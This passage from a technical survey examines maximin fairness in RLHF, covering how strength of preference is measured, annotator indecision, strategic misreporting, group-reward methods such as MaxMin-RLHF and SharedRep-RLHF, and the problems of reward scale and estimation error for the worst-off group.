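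Kaufmann and colleagues also propose a measure of whether a model has learned strength of preference, called the Pearson distance correlation. It correlates the true and predicted sizes of the utility difference across random pairs of responses, ignoring which response is better. A score of 1 means the model has learned the relative sizes perfectly, and 0 means it has learned nothing about them. The measure requires true utilities, so researchers can calculate it exactly only in simulations. In simulations with artificial response times, ResponseRank matched Bradley–Terry training while using 61 to 83 per cent as much data.

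The results with real people were mixed. The researchers used MultiPref, a dataset with 227 annotators and four judgements of each comparison. Response time was not a useful signal, perhaps because the annotators also had to explain their choices. Asking whether a preference was slight or clear raised the score on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, by 0.6 points, which could easily be chance. Using agreement between the four annotators raised the score by 3 points.

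However, agreement is the wrong signal for a maximin objective. The two users in the running example disagree about a and b, which would suggest that their preferences are weak, although each has as much at stake as possible. Users agree most when a difference is easy to see but matters little to everyone. A method that learns from agreement therefore gives the least weight to the conflicts that determine who is worst off.

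Response times do not have this fault if the designer compares them within one person and trains a separate reward function for each person. Under reasonable assumptions, a full ranking of one person's utility differences determines that person's cardinal utilities. The ranking still does not allow comparisons between people, since someone who answers twice as fast does not necessarily care twice as much.

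### When people cannot decide

All these methods assume that there is a strength of preference to find. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, looked for signs of indecision, such as hedging or going back and forth, in interviews with 20 people, each of whom made three choices about who should receive a donated kidney. They found such signs in 18 of the interviews, and eight interviews had them in at least two of the three choices. One participant, choosing between a patient with a dependant and a patient who would live longer, said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision."

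Flanigan and Si distinguish conflict from indifference. Suppose a person gives equal weight to two considerations. If one favours the first option by 0.8 and the other favours the second by 0.7, they nearly cancel, leaving a net score of 0.05. If the two scores are 0.1 and 0, the net score is also 0.05, but hardly anything is at stake. The Bradley–Terry model predicts close to even odds in both cases, and someone forced to name a price might give a small amount in both. But in the first case, each option involves a serious loss that the net score doesn't show.

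Persistent conflict may also mean that a person has no cardinal utility function, because the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions require that a person can compare any two options. The interviews suggest that a designer should not treat every forced answer as a settled judgement, although they do not show that people would remain undecided after more thought.

Flanigan and Si simulated three ways undecided people might choose when they have to: tossing a coin, following the single most important consideration, and favouring the patient most like themselves. The errors in the estimated weights were 14 to 24 per cent of the largest possible error. Decisions lost at most 2.6 per cent of the available utility on average, but the losses from the worst decisions were 17 to 39 per cent of the largest possible loss.

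Allowing simulated people to answer "undecided" made the estimated weights much more accurate. With a moderate amount of indecision, the total error in the weights fell below 0.05 after about 25 questions, on a scale where the maximum is 2. After 100 questions it was 0.014, compared with 0.16 when people had to choose and 0.34 when the designer discarded undecided answers. Letting people also say whether they were conflicted or indifferent added almost no accuracy. The simulated people reported indecision honestly, but real people might answer "undecided" to avoid hard questions.

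Flanigan and Si also point out that some preferences concern the whole policy. For example, a user may want an assistant's mistakes not to fall mainly on one group of people. No choice, rating or price that the user gives for a single prompt can reveal this preference, because the user's answer depends on what the assistant does on other prompts.

### Reporting a false strength

People who know that a designer will use their answers in a maximin objective have reason to understate their utilities. If user 2 reports half their true utilities, the designer gives b two thirds of the time, so user 2's true utility rises from 0.5 to 0.67 and user 1's falls to 0.33. If user 2 reports a tenth of their true utilities, the designer gives b 91 per cent of the time.

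Range normalisation prevents this lie, but a user can still gain by lying about intermediate responses. Suppose c is really worth 0.7 to both users. With honest reports, the designer always gives c, and both get 0.7. If user 1 claims that c is worth only 0.5, the best policy gives a one sixth of the time and c otherwise. User 1 then gets 0.75 and user 2 gets 0.58.

User 1 has to know something about user 2 to plan that lie. In *Fair and Efficient Allocations Without Obvious Manipulations*, Psomas and Verma (2022) study lies that require no such knowledge. A rule is obviously manipulable if some false report gives a person a better worst-case or best-case result than the truth would, across everything others might report. They consider dividing indivisible items without payments, where a person's value for a set of items is the sum of their values for each item, and each person's values for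 all the items add up to 1. They prove that every rule that always maximises the lowest utility is obviously manipulable, even if it chooses at random among the allocations that do so.

In one example, three people divide four items, which the first person values at 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1. If this person reports honestly, they may get only the last item. This happens if the second person wants only the third item and the third person values the items at 0.05, 0.05, 0.9 and 0. The second person must then get the third item, and giving the third person the first two maximizes the lowest utility. But if the first person claims that the last item is worthless and the other three are worth a third each, the rule must give them at least one of those three, whatever the others report. This raises their worst result from 0.1 to 0.3.

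By contrast, with three or more people, maximising the sum of utilities is not obviously manipulable if the rule breaks ties suitably. The worst that can happen to a person under that rule is getting nothing, and no report can rule that out. People may still gain by lying when they know what others will report.

The theorem concerns dividing up items, so it does not directly apply to an assistant whose users share one policy. But those users are also tempted to exaggerate. Under a minimum over individuals, this temptation does not shrink as the number of users grows, because a single very low report can still determine the policy. Taking the minimum over large groups gives each person's report less influence, although members of a group can still gain by exaggerating together.

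Paid labellers have less to gain from the resulting policy, but their pay can distort their answers in another way. Whitfill and Slocum paid about 15 dollars an hour, with bonuses for answers that matched those of other labellers. On a small test set, the labellers' answers matched about 67 per cent of the time. The bonus discourages carelessness, but it also rewards labellers for guessing the common view, so a labeller with a strong, unusual preference loses money by reporting it.

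## Training language models for the worst-off group

Most attempts to train a language model for its worst-off users build on *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty and colleagues). *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) calls it the de facto framework for treating diverse preferences fairly. The designer collects ordinary pairwise choices, sorts the annotators into groups, fits one reward model to each group, and trains a single policy to raise the reward of whichever group has the lowest. The method therefore takes the minimum over learned group rewards, which substitute for the utilities of individuals.

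### One reward model for two groups

Suppose 80 per cent of annotators belong to a group that picks a over b 90 per cent of the time, and the rest belong to a group that picks a 10 per cent of the time. In the pooled data, a wins 74 per cent of comparisons. A single reward model fitted to these data predicts 74 per cent for everybody, which is wrong by 16 percentage points for the majority and 64 for the minority. With two groups, the error for each group is the difference between the two groups' choice rates (here 0.8) multiplied by the share of annotators outside that group.

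Chakraborty and colleagues turn this into a lower bound on how much worse single-reward training serves group $u$ than a policy trained for that group alone. If rewards are weighted sums of features, their derivation gives

$$\text{gap}_u\;\ge\;\frac{\lambda}{64\,\tau^2 L F^2}\;\epsilon_u^2\,(1-s_u)^2.$$

Here $s_u$ is the group's share of annotators and $\epsilon_u$ measures how distinctive its choices are. With two groups, $\epsilon_u$ is the difference between their choice rates. The constants $\lambda$, $L$ and $F$ depend on the features and the policy, and $\tau$ is the penalty for deviating from the reference policy.

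The published theorem leaves out both squares, although the derivation in its appendix produces them, so the printed bound is too strong. For the minority in our example, the last two factors come to 0.41 with the squares and 0.64 without them. The proof also drops the factor that makes each policy's probabilities add up to 1, so it treats two rewards that differ only by a constant as if they led to different policies. There is little reason to trust the exact bound, but the errors of 16 and 64 points do not depend on it.

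The paper calls this an impossibility result, but its benchmark is a policy made for one group, and no shared policy can match that for two groups that want different things. In the running example, even the maximin mix of a and b leaves each user 0.5 short of their own best. The theorem explains why pooling neglects a small, distinctive group, but it does not show that maximin does better. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) makes the same diagnosis and likewise leaves the behaviour of deployed systems to later work.

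### Sorting annotators and training on the lowest group

When the groups are unknown, the designer chooses the number of groups and starts with one reward model for each. The designer assigns each annotator to the group whose model gives the highest probability to that annotator's choices taken together, then refits each model to the choices of its group's members. These two steps repeat until the groups stop changing.

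This is a coarser version of the EM-DPO procedure because it treats an annotator who only probably belongs to a group as a full member.

Policy training is a version of the weights game described earlier in which each step puts all the weight on the group that currently has the lowest average reward. The step uses PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to train the policy to increase that group's reward, with the usual penalty for moving away from the reference policy.

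### Positive reviews and short reviews

The first experiment used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to continue film reviews. Chakraborty and colleagues simulated annotators, 80 per cent of whom always chose the review that a sentiment classifier rated as more positive, while the other 20 per cent always chose the shorter one. Training on a single reward produced very positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted. Maximin training produced reviews that were both positive and short.

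A short, positive review satisfied both groups, so their preferences did not conflict. Maximising the sum of the two groups' rewards could also have produced such reviews. The experiment did not include this baseline, so it supports learning the groups' rewards separately but does not test whether maximising the minimum reward works better than maximising the sum.

### Simulated annotators with opposite tastes

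The second set of experiments used Tulu2-7B, an open chat model with 7 billion parameters, and groups that did disagree. GPT-4 simulated the annotators, following a different instruction for each group. In one dataset, the first group preferred answers that a primary school pupil could understand, and the second preferred answers that only a doctoral student in the field could follow. In another, one group preferred concise answers and the other preferred very informative ones. In a third, one group preferred friendly, witty answers and the other preferred unfriendly ones. Each group had 40 simulated users, 30 for training and 10 for testing.

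The researchers first trained a single reward model on the pupil and doctoral groups, in different proportions, and measured how often it predicted each group's choices:

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for majority | Accuracy for minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.668 | 0.704 |
| 2:1 | 0.728 | 0.488 |
| 6:1 | 0.724 | 0.452 |
| 10:1 | 0.716 | 0.420 |

Most of the reward model's loss of accuracy on the minority's choices occurs while the imbalance between the groups is still small. Once the majority is twice as large, the model predicts those choices less accurately than a coin toss would. Even so, if both groups judged the same test pairs, they must have agreed on at least 37 per cent of them, because a single reward model can match only one group's choice on each pair where they disagree.

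With 60 training users split evenly between two groups, the clustering placed everyone correctly after four rounds. This was an easy case, since all users in a group followed the same instruction and the researchers knew there were two groups.

For the trained policies, GPT-4 compared answers to 50 test prompts with those of the original Tulu2-7B, once for each group's taste. The table shows how often each policy won, with the group that becomes the minority second:

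| Dataset | Maximin | Single reward, 1:1 | Single reward, 10:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pupil / doctoral student | 57.50 / 60.00 | 56.00 / 51.97 | 55.11 / 45.08 |
| Concise / informative | 54.50 / 56.00 | 53.73 / 54.00 | 53.96 / 45.98 |
| Friendly / unfriendly | 57.78 / 55.56 | 55.85 / 52.62 | 56.00 / 45.00 |

Compared with the single reward at 10:1, maximin raises the lower win rate by between 8.5 and 12.4 points without reducing the majority's win rate. But the annotators in the clustering experiment were evenly divided, so the fairest comparison is with the single reward at 1:1, where the gains are 5.5, 0.8 and 2.9 points. With about 50 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of roughly 7 points, so gains of this size could easily be due to chance. The results are good evidence that a lopsided dataset harms the minority, but much weaker evidence that maximin helps once the data are balanced.

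### The zero and unit of a group's reward

The training loop compares the groups' average rewards to find the lowest. Chakraborty and colleagues do not specify a zero or unit for these rewards, or argue that they are comparable between groups. Fitting rewards to comparisons cannot determine their zero, because comparisons contain no information about reward levels.

This can defeat the method. In the running example, let each user represent a group, and suppose the second group's reward model scores every response 3 points higher. It still predicts that group's choices exactly as well as before. But the second group's rewards now run from 3 to 4 and the first group's from 0 to 1, so the first group scores lowest at every step of the loop. Without a penalty, the policy ends up always giving response a, as if the designer had trained it for the first group alone.

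Real reward models show unexplained differences in level. Song, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All*, used eight leading reward models to score abstracts of research papers from eight fields. They assumed the abstracts were equally good because experts had written them all, but every model's average scores differed significantly between fields. They interpret this as unfairness to people who work in the lower-scoring fields. The differences may also arise because standard training never compares an answer to a physics question with an answer to an economics question, so nothing puts their scores on the same scale. Under either explanation, a designer who takes a minimum over groups that ask about different subjects may select a group because of these offsets rather than its members' welfare.

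The models also differ in overall scale, so Song and colleagues divide each model's largest gap between fields by its mean score. The results range from about 10 to 263 per cent in absolute value, and one is −112 per cent because that model's mean was negative. Dividing by the mean makes sense only if the scores have a meaningful zero. A gap of 0.5 is 50 per cent of a mean of 1, but adding 4 to every score would reduce it to 10 per cent without changing any predicted preference.

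The fitted unit is no more secure, since it depends on how consistently a group chooses, as it does for individuals.

Win rates avoid some of these problems, but they measure improvement over the original model, not how well that model served each group to begin with. The original model has a win rate of 50 per cent for both groups by construction. Tulu2-7B was presumably polite before the experiment, which would put the group that wanted unfriendly answers well behind. That group's win rate of 55.56 per cent does not show whether it caught up with the other group, at 57.78 per cent. A win also counts the same whether the new answer is slightly better or far better. The win rates suggest that both groups gained from training, but not that the lowest reward is as high as it could be. To test that, the researchers would have had to choose a common scale, report each group's average reward on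 it, and compare the lowest average with what other policies achieve.

### Several parties on an assumed scale

Zhong and colleagues state their scale explicitly. They assume that the designer knows which party made each choice, where a party can be one person or a group. The reward of party $m$ is

$$R_m(x,y)=\theta_m\cdot\phi(x,y)+C_0,$$

where $\phi$ is a list of features, $\theta_m$ contains the party's weights on them, and the constant $C_0$ is the same for all parties. The constant cancels from every comparison, but it must be large enough to keep all rewards positive, because Nash welfare, the geometric mean, requires positive rewards.

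The paper warns that different constants can lead to different policies. In the two-user example, suppose the policy must always give the same response, as in the paper's theorems for this model. The product of the two rewards is $C_0(1+C_0)$ for a or b and $(0.4+C_0)^2$ for c. Nash welfare therefore selects c if the constant is below 0.8, and a or b if it is above. The theory requires a constant above 1 here, so Nash welfare cannot select the compromise, c. As the constant grows, ranking policies by Nash welfare becomes more like ranking them by the sum of rewards.

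Maximin does not have this problem, because the constant is the same for everybody. But its result can also depend on where zero is set for the features. Suppose responses a, b and c have features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4), and user 1 cares only about the first feature and user 2 only about the second. Adding 0.5 to the first feature of every response does not change how either user compares the responses. But it raises all of user 1's rewards by 0.5 and none of user 2's, so the best single response for the worse-off user changes from c to b. The features usually come from inside a language model, where zero has no particular meaning, so the assumption of a common scale depends on how the features are centred.

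Given the scale, the method comes with a guarantee. It assumes that all parties' weights lie in a shared space of $r$ dimensions, far fewer than the $d$ features, and estimates that space from everyone's choices together. It then scores each policy by the lowest welfare that is plausible given the remaining uncertainty, and picks the policy with the highest score. With $M$ parties and $n$ comparisons from each, the welfare of this policy falls short of the best possible by at most a constant times

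$$C^*\sqrt{\frac1n\Big(r^2+\frac{d\,r^2\log d}{M}+\log\frac M\delta\Big)}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. The factor $C^*$ is small when the comparisons cover the kinds of response that the best policy gives.

The middle term shows the benefit of sharing, because the parties divide the work of learning the common space. The formula is the same for average welfare, Nash welfare and the minimum, so on this analysis the minimum requires the same order of data as the other two. However, the guarantee compares the policy only with others that never randomise. In the running example, the benchmark is the 0.4 that c gives both users, not the 0.5 from the even mix.

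Zhong and colleagues tested the method in a simulation with 24 parties in three clusters and no language model. More data did not help the pooled reward models much, because a single reward cannot represent three clusters with different preferences. The policy trained for Nash welfare also achieved a higher minimum reward than a pooled policy, but the researchers did not report training for the minimum directly. Parties with cyclic preferences have no utility function, so for them the researchers average the parties' margins of victory in pairwise comparisons. That version does not use a minimum, so it gives the worst-off party no special protection.

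### Comparing training losses

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, extend the maximin idea to DPO. They minimise the largest training loss of any group:

$$\min_\pi\;\max_g\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi,\mathcal{D}_g),$$

where $\mathcal{D}_g$ contains group $g$'s choices. The algorithm keeps a weight for each group, raises the weights of groups with high losses, and corrects for group size so that small groups are not at a disadvantage.

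The loss measures how badly the policy predicts a group's recorded choices. It depends only on reward differences, so the arbitrary zero doesn't affect it, but it doesn't reliably identify the worst-off group. Suppose two groups have the same utilities, with a difference of 2 between the responses in every pair, but one group chooses half as consistently as the other. The more consistent group picks the better response 88 per cent of the time, and the lowest average loss any policy can reach for it is 0.37. The other group picks the better response 73 per cent of the time, and its lowest possible loss is 0.58. Even a policy that predicts both groups perfectly leaves the second with the higher loss, so the algorithm keeps increasing that group's weight although its loss can't be reduced further. A group with a low loss may also be poorly served, because a policy can rank the two responses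 in every recorded pair correctly and still usually give some third response.

Ramesh and colleagues also put the group's name in the prompt, which removes the conflict between groups because the policy can answer each one differently. They prove that, with the group in the prompt and the usual penalty, ordinary training gives the same policy as maximising the lowest group's reward. In practice, the reweighting still helps because groups compete for the model's limited capacity and for influence on training.

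The researchers tested the method on Gemma-2B, a small open model, using survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. They trained it with a variant of DPO that pushes the preferred answer's advantage towards a fixed target. Compared with the same training without group weights, the method lowered the highest loss of any country and raised the lowest accuracy. Most of the extra weight went to the two countries that had started out behind. The results show a more even fit to the survey data, which is useful if the aim is to represent each country's views, but they do not measure anyone's satisfaction with the answers.

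### Comparing each group with its own best

In one of the more recent successors to *MaxMin-RLHF*, Mukherjee and colleagues keep its objective but learn the rewards with a model that the groups partly share. They also claim that the group with the lowest reward is the one whose reward produces the most spread-out distribution of responses. This isn't true in general, because adding a constant to one group's rewards can change which group has the lowest reward without changing that distribution.

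*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* instead uses the ratio described earlier, a group's best achievable average utility divided by its actual average. The training algorithm keeps one mix of responses for each group. A user receives a weighted blend of the mixes for all the groups they belong to, and each comparison they make updates all of those mixes. The number of comparisons needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but in inverse proportion to the size of the smallest group. On the coffee ratings, the algorithm kept its advantage over Nash learning when the simulated choices became noisier. At a consistency of 4, its largest ratio was 1.09, compared with 1.27 for Nash learning.

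Which group counts as worst served can depend on whether groups are compared by their utility or by the ratio of the utility they could get to the utility they do get. If one group could get 0.9 and gets 0.45, its ratio is 2. If another could get 0.2 and gets 0.19, its ratio is about 1.05. The first group is worse served by the ratio, although its utility is more than twice as high.

The methods therefore disagree about what "worst off" means, and their measures respond differently to changes in one group's scale:

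| Method | Quantity compared between groups | Affected by that group's zero? | Affected by its unit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chakraborty and colleagues; Mukherjee and colleagues | Average learned reward | Yes | Yes |
| Zhong and colleagues | Average learned reward plus a shared constant | Yes | Yes |
| Chidambaram and colleagues | Regret | No | Yes |
| Ramesh and colleagues | Training loss | No | Yes |
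| *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* | Best achievable average utility divided by actual average | Yes | No |

Every method in the table has at least one of the two problems. Dividing each group's regret by its range would avoid both, but that is range normalisation, which has the faults already described.

### Groups as stand-ins for individuals

Designers group people because most individuals make too few choices to train a separate reward model for each. Grouping discards disagreement within each group, sometimes before training begins. Ramesh and colleagues recorded each country's most popular answer as the preferred one and a random other answer as the rejected one. If 40 per cent of a country's respondents chose one answer and 35 per cent another, the training data look the same as if everyone had chosen the first. The method helps prevent a country's preferences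 from being outweighed by those of other countries, but it does nothing for people who disagree with their own country's most popular answer.

A reward model fitted to a group's pooled choices reflects some of the disagreement within the group but distorts it. Suppose everyone in a group has a utility difference of 2 between a and b, nine in ten prefer a, and all have a consistency of 1. The average difference is 1.6 in favour of a. The group chooses a in 80.5 per cent of comparisons, so the fitted reward difference is only 1.42. A divided group therefore appears to have less at stake than it does, even on average.

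*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* measures how well a group represents its members with a quantity it calls the residual. This is the average utility members would have if each got their own favourite response, minus their average under the group's best shared mix. One part of the residual comes from disagreement within the group, and the other is the utility lost by staying close to the reference policy. With enough data, the trained policy's average utility for the group falls short of the group's best by at most the residual times $D(\beta)-1$, where $D(\beta)$ is the distortion bound given earlier.

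Suppose nine in ten members of a group get a utility of 1 from a and 0 from b, and the rest get the reverse. The best shared policy gives an average utility of 0.9, and the residual is 0.1. At a consistency of 4.6, the general bound guarantees the group an average of 0.38, while this bound guarantees 0.77.

A small residual also limits how many members can do much worse under the group's best policy than under their favourite policy. With a residual of 0.1, at most a fifth of them can fall short by 0.5 or more. The residual does not limit how badly those members do, though, and in this example a tenth of the group gets nothing. The designer can't calculate the residual from comparisons alone, since it depends on how much utility each member gets.

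Groups found by clustering should have smaller residuals than demographic groups, because their members have made similar choices. But a designer can find older people or Nigerians and ask them whether the assistant serves them well, which is harder to do with a group defined only by choices in the data.

Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a designer does not always need groups. They took a dataset of 2,387 annotators' comparisons between language model responses, described the responses with 15 features, and fitted separate weights for each annotator. They then calculated how well different rules would serve each person, again counting a coin toss as zero. Some people ended up below zero under the policy with the highest average utility, under standard training on pooled choices, and under a rule that settles each question as a randomly chosen annotator would.

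The researchers next required every annotator's utility to stay above a floor and maximised average utility under that constraint. The highest floor that everyone can have is the maximin value. When several policies reach it, this method, unlike leximin, picks the one with the highest average. The average fell as the researchers raised the floor towards zero, because protecting a small number of annotators lowered everybody else's utility. Those annotators can determine the policy when the objective is a minimum over individuals, but a group average would have hidden them. The calculation assumes that 15 features capture what people care about, and the researchers did not train a language model on the result.

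## Estimation error and who counts as worst off

When the objective is to maximize the lowest individual utility, an error in one person's estimated utility can change the whole policy. Suppose 100 users are all equally well off, and the designer measures each one's utility with an independent, normally distributed error of standard deviation $s$. The average of the estimates has a standard error of only $0.1s$, but the lowest estimate is, on average, $2.51s$ below the users' true utility. This gap is $1.54s$ with 10 users and $3.24s$ with 1,000, so the minimum becomes less accurate as users are added, even though the average becomes more accurate.

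A designer who then tries to raise the lowest estimate helps the user whose utility was underestimated the most. If some users' utilities are harder to measure, that user will usually be one of them. Suppose 90 of the 100 users have an error of 0.05 and the other ten have an error of 0.2. One of the ten will have the lowest estimate about 95 per cent of the time, although they are no worse off than anyone else.

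Groups have the same problem when some are small. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, studied how developers measure gaps in a model's accuracy between groups. If ten groups of 25 people all have a true accuracy of 80 per cent, the lowest measured accuracy will be about 67 per cent on average. Lum and colleagues show that the usual summaries of such gaps are too large. For the variance across groups they give the exact excess:

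$$\mathbb{E}[\text{observed variance}]=\text{true variance}+\text{average squared standard error}.$$

In a widely used income dataset, gaps in accuracy were significant under the uncorrected measures but not after correction. Some developers avoid the problem by dropping small groups, but a maximin designer who does this excludes some of the people most likely to need protection.

### What training does to the errors

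The lowest estimated utility tends to be too low before training and too high afterwards. Suppose ten users each have a different favourite response and get a utility equal to its probability. The best policy gives each of them 0.1. Now suppose the designer's estimate of each user's utility is off by a constant, and these errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.02. The designer gives less probability to users who seem well off and more to the others until all ten estimates are equal, at about 0.1. The lowest true utility is then about 0.07 on average, and it belongs to the user whose utility the designer overestimated the most. The designer can't detect this from the estimates, because they are all equal. These errors would not affect a designer who maximises the sum of utilities, because adding a constant to a user's utility doesn't change which policy has the highest sum.

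Small groups are most exposed to this effect. *Uncertainty and the Social Planner's Problem* (Cousins, 2022) argues that a planner with little data on minority groups is more likely to overfit to them, so a model that seems fair in training can be systematically biased against them. The remedy is to collect enough data from every group.

If every user's estimated utility is within $e$ of the truth under every policy, the policy that maximizes the lowest estimated utility has a lowest true utility within $2e$ of the best achievable. The same limit holds for maximizing average utility if the average error is within $e$. Independent errors largely cancel in an average, but a maximin designer has to control the largest error.

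### Shrinkage, cautious estimates and pooling

One remedy is to pull each estimate towards the average, and to pull harder when the estimate is less reliable. This is called shrinkage. If $y_i$ is the raw estimate for person $i$, $s_i$ its standard error, $m$ the average and $v$ the true variance between people, the shrunken estimate is

$$\hat u_i=m+\frac{v}{v+s_i^2}\,(y_i-m).$$

The designer can estimate $v$ by rearranging the formula for the observed variance. Suppose the satisfaction estimates for 100 users have an average of 6 and a variance of 2.5, and each has a squared standard error of 1.5. The true variance $v$ is then about 1, and the designer should move every estimate 60 per cent of the way to the average.

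If satisfaction and errors are both normally distributed, the lowest raw estimate will be about 2.0, while the worst-off user's true satisfaction will be about 3.5. After shrinkage, the lowest estimate will be about 4.4. This is the expected true satisfaction of the user with the lowest raw estimate, who usually isn't the worst off. It overestimates the true minimum because shrunken estimates vary less than users' true satisfaction does.

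A more cautious designer can subtract a margin for uncertainty from each raw estimate. For two users in the same population, this has the opposite effect to shrinkage:

| | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw estimate | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| Standard error | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| After shrinkage | 4.0 | 5.4 |
| Raw estimate minus one standard error | 3.0 | 1.0 |

User A counts as worse off than user B after shrinkage, but B counts as far worse off under the cautious estimate. Shrinkage assumes that the designer had no reason, before measuring, to expect B to differ from anyone else. That assumption fails if, for example, speakers of a minority language answer fewer surveys and also get worse replies. Shrinkage would then move their estimates towards those of the well-served majority. The cautious estimate doesn't need that assumption, but it lets the policy depend on whoever the designer knows least about.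 Which error is worse depends on whether the designer would rather overlook someone in serious need or take help from a person known to need it.

Pooling is a third option. If ten similar people share one estimate, its error falls by a factor of about 3.2, but the estimate no longer reflects any differences between them. A designer can also pool only part of the estimate, by assuming that people share some preferences and differ in others.

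### Sharing features between groups

Mukherjee and colleagues apply partial pooling to the maximin training loop. In their method, SharedRep-RLHF, the reward of group $u$ is

$$r_u(x,y)=\phi(x,y)\cdot B\,w_u.$$

Here $\phi$ is a list of $d$ features taken from a language model, and $B$ combines them into a much smaller number $K$ of traits, such as brevity. All groups share $B$, but each has its own trait weights $w_u$, which are non-negative and add up to 1. The designer has to know which group each annotator belongs to.

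With separate reward models, the bound on a group's estimation error shrinks like $\sqrt{d/N_u}$, where $N_u$ is the number of comparisons from that group. Mukherjee and colleagues state a bound for their method that shrinks like $\sqrt{d/N}$, where $N$ is the total number of comparisons from all groups. For a minority that supplies 1 per cent of the comparisons, this bound would be about ten times smaller.

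This can't be right in general. A group that supplied no comparisons would have the same guarantee, even though the data would contain no information about its weights. The proof mistakenly measures one group's estimation error on every group's comparisons. Sharing still helps, because everyone's data help to estimate $B$ and the minority's own data only have to determine its weights, which amount to a single number when there are two traits. The guarantee from Zhong and colleagues, described earlier, has this more plausible form, with one term for the shared space and another for each party's own part.

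Mukherjee and colleagues also calculate how many comparisons are enough for the maximin objective. One part of this number is familiar from ordinary RLHF and grows like $1/\varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted loss. The other part is the comparisons needed to identify the worst-off group. It grows roughly like $1/\Delta^4$, where $\Delta$ measures how clearly that group differs from the next, so halving $\Delta$ multiplies this part by about 16.

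The designer may not need to know which of two similar groups is worse off, which takes a lot of data to find out. The $2e$ limit above implies that accurate estimates for both groups are enough to choose a good policy, even if their order remains uncertain. The best policy also often leaves several groups tied for last, in which case there is no single worst-off group to identify.

The experiments used simulated groups with a known scoring formula for each. In the film review test, the majority wanted short reviews, and the minority's score was 70 per cent positive tone and 30 per cent brevity. In the mathematics test, both groups gave a correct answer 20 per cent of the weight. The rest went to brevity for the majority and to step-by-step, Socratic explanation for the minority. The table gives the minority's average score:

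| Minority share | Film reviews, MaxMin-RLHF | Film reviews, SharedRep-RLHF | Mathematics, MaxMin-RLHF | Mathematics, SharedRep-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

Maximin training on the true scores reached 0.808 for the minority on film reviews and 0.415 on mathematics.

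The improvement on film reviews is larger than it appears from these figures. Under MaxMin-RLHF, the majority had the lower score at every minority share, and it scored 0.445 when that share was 1 per cent. SharedRep-RLHF raised the majority's score to 0.693, which left the minority with the lower score, so the lower score rose from 0.445 to 0.687. This comparison assumes that the two groups' scores are on the same scale, as the maximin objective also does.

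On mathematics, sharing helped when the minority was small and hurt when it was larger. This would make sense if the shared traits fit the minority imperfectly, because a group with enough data of its own gains little from the others. But MaxMin-RLHF also did worse with a 5 per cent minority than with a 1 per cent one, although more data should not hurt it. The reported margins of error are only about 0.003, so they probably leave out the variation between training runs.

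A third test used assistant dialogues. The minority wanted only helpful replies, while the majority cared mostly about avoiding harm. With a 1 per cent minority, SharedRep-RLHF raised the minority's score from −0.038 to 0.017 but lowered the majority's from −0.119 to −0.329. The majority was already worse off, so the new method did worse by the maximin standard. A small group is more likely to be measured badly, but it isn't necessarily the worst off.

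### The entropy lemma

The number of samples required depends on $\Delta$, which is a gap in entropy, not utility. Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. The policy $\nu_u$ is what ordinary RLHF would produce if the designer trained for group $u$ alone. By the lemma mentioned earlier, the worst-off group under the maximin policy is the one whose $\nu_u$ has the highest entropy, and $\Delta$ is the difference between that entropy and the next highest.

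Two groups and two responses are enough to test this. Let the reference policy give a and b equal probability, and set $\tau=1$. Both groups prefer a, group 1 by 2 points and group 2 by 1 point. Their own best policies give a 88 and 73 per cent of the time, with entropies of 0.37 and 0.58. The lemma therefore selects group 2. But these figures depend only on reward differences, and the designer can set the zeros in several ways:

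| How the designer sets zero | Group 1: a, b | Group 2: a, b | Worse-off group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each group's worst response is 0 | 2, 0 | 1, 0 | Group 2 |
| Each group's best response is 0 | 0, −2 | 0, −1 | Group 1 |
| Group 2 starts 3 points higher | 2, 0 | 4, 3 | Group 1 |

The lemma is right only in the first row. Its proof drops the factor that makes each $\nu_u$ add up to 1, and that factor contains the information about the group's level. The proof also replaces an average over the trained policy's responses with an average over responses from the group's own best policy. Correcting the first mistake alone is not enough. If the designer chooses zeros that make the dropped factors equal, the maximin policy gives response $a$ about 81 per cent of the time and the two groups tie, but the lemma still selects group 2.

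The lemma also makes noisy choosers look badly off. Suppose both groups prefer a by 2 points, but group 2 chooses half as consistently. Its fitted difference is 1, so its distribution is more spread out and the lemma counts it as the worst off. A group looks the same if it hardly cares which reply it gets, or if it has so little data that the fitting procedure keeps its reward close to flat. If the procedure doesn't restrain the reward in this way, a very small group can instead look extremely well off. For example, if its only three comparisons all favour a, the best-fitting difference is infinite and the entropy is zero.

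The training algorithm compares average rewards, so the lemma affects the theoretical guarantee but not the experiments. The algorithm also subtracts a margin for uncertainty, which discourages the policy from using responses unlike those in the data. Because the margin is the same for every group, it can't change which group comes last.

### Where to collect more feedback

All these corrections use data the designer already has. The designer can also choose whom to ask next, and the best choice depends on the objective. Suppose the designer can collect 10,000 comparisons, and a group's error is proportional to $1/\sqrt n$ when it supplies $n$ of them. If a 1 per cent minority supplies 1 per cent of the comparisons, its error is ten times the majority's. An equal split cuts the minority's error by a factor of seven, but raises both the majority's error and the error in the population average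 by about 40 per cent. A designer who cares only about the average should therefore prefer the proportional split.

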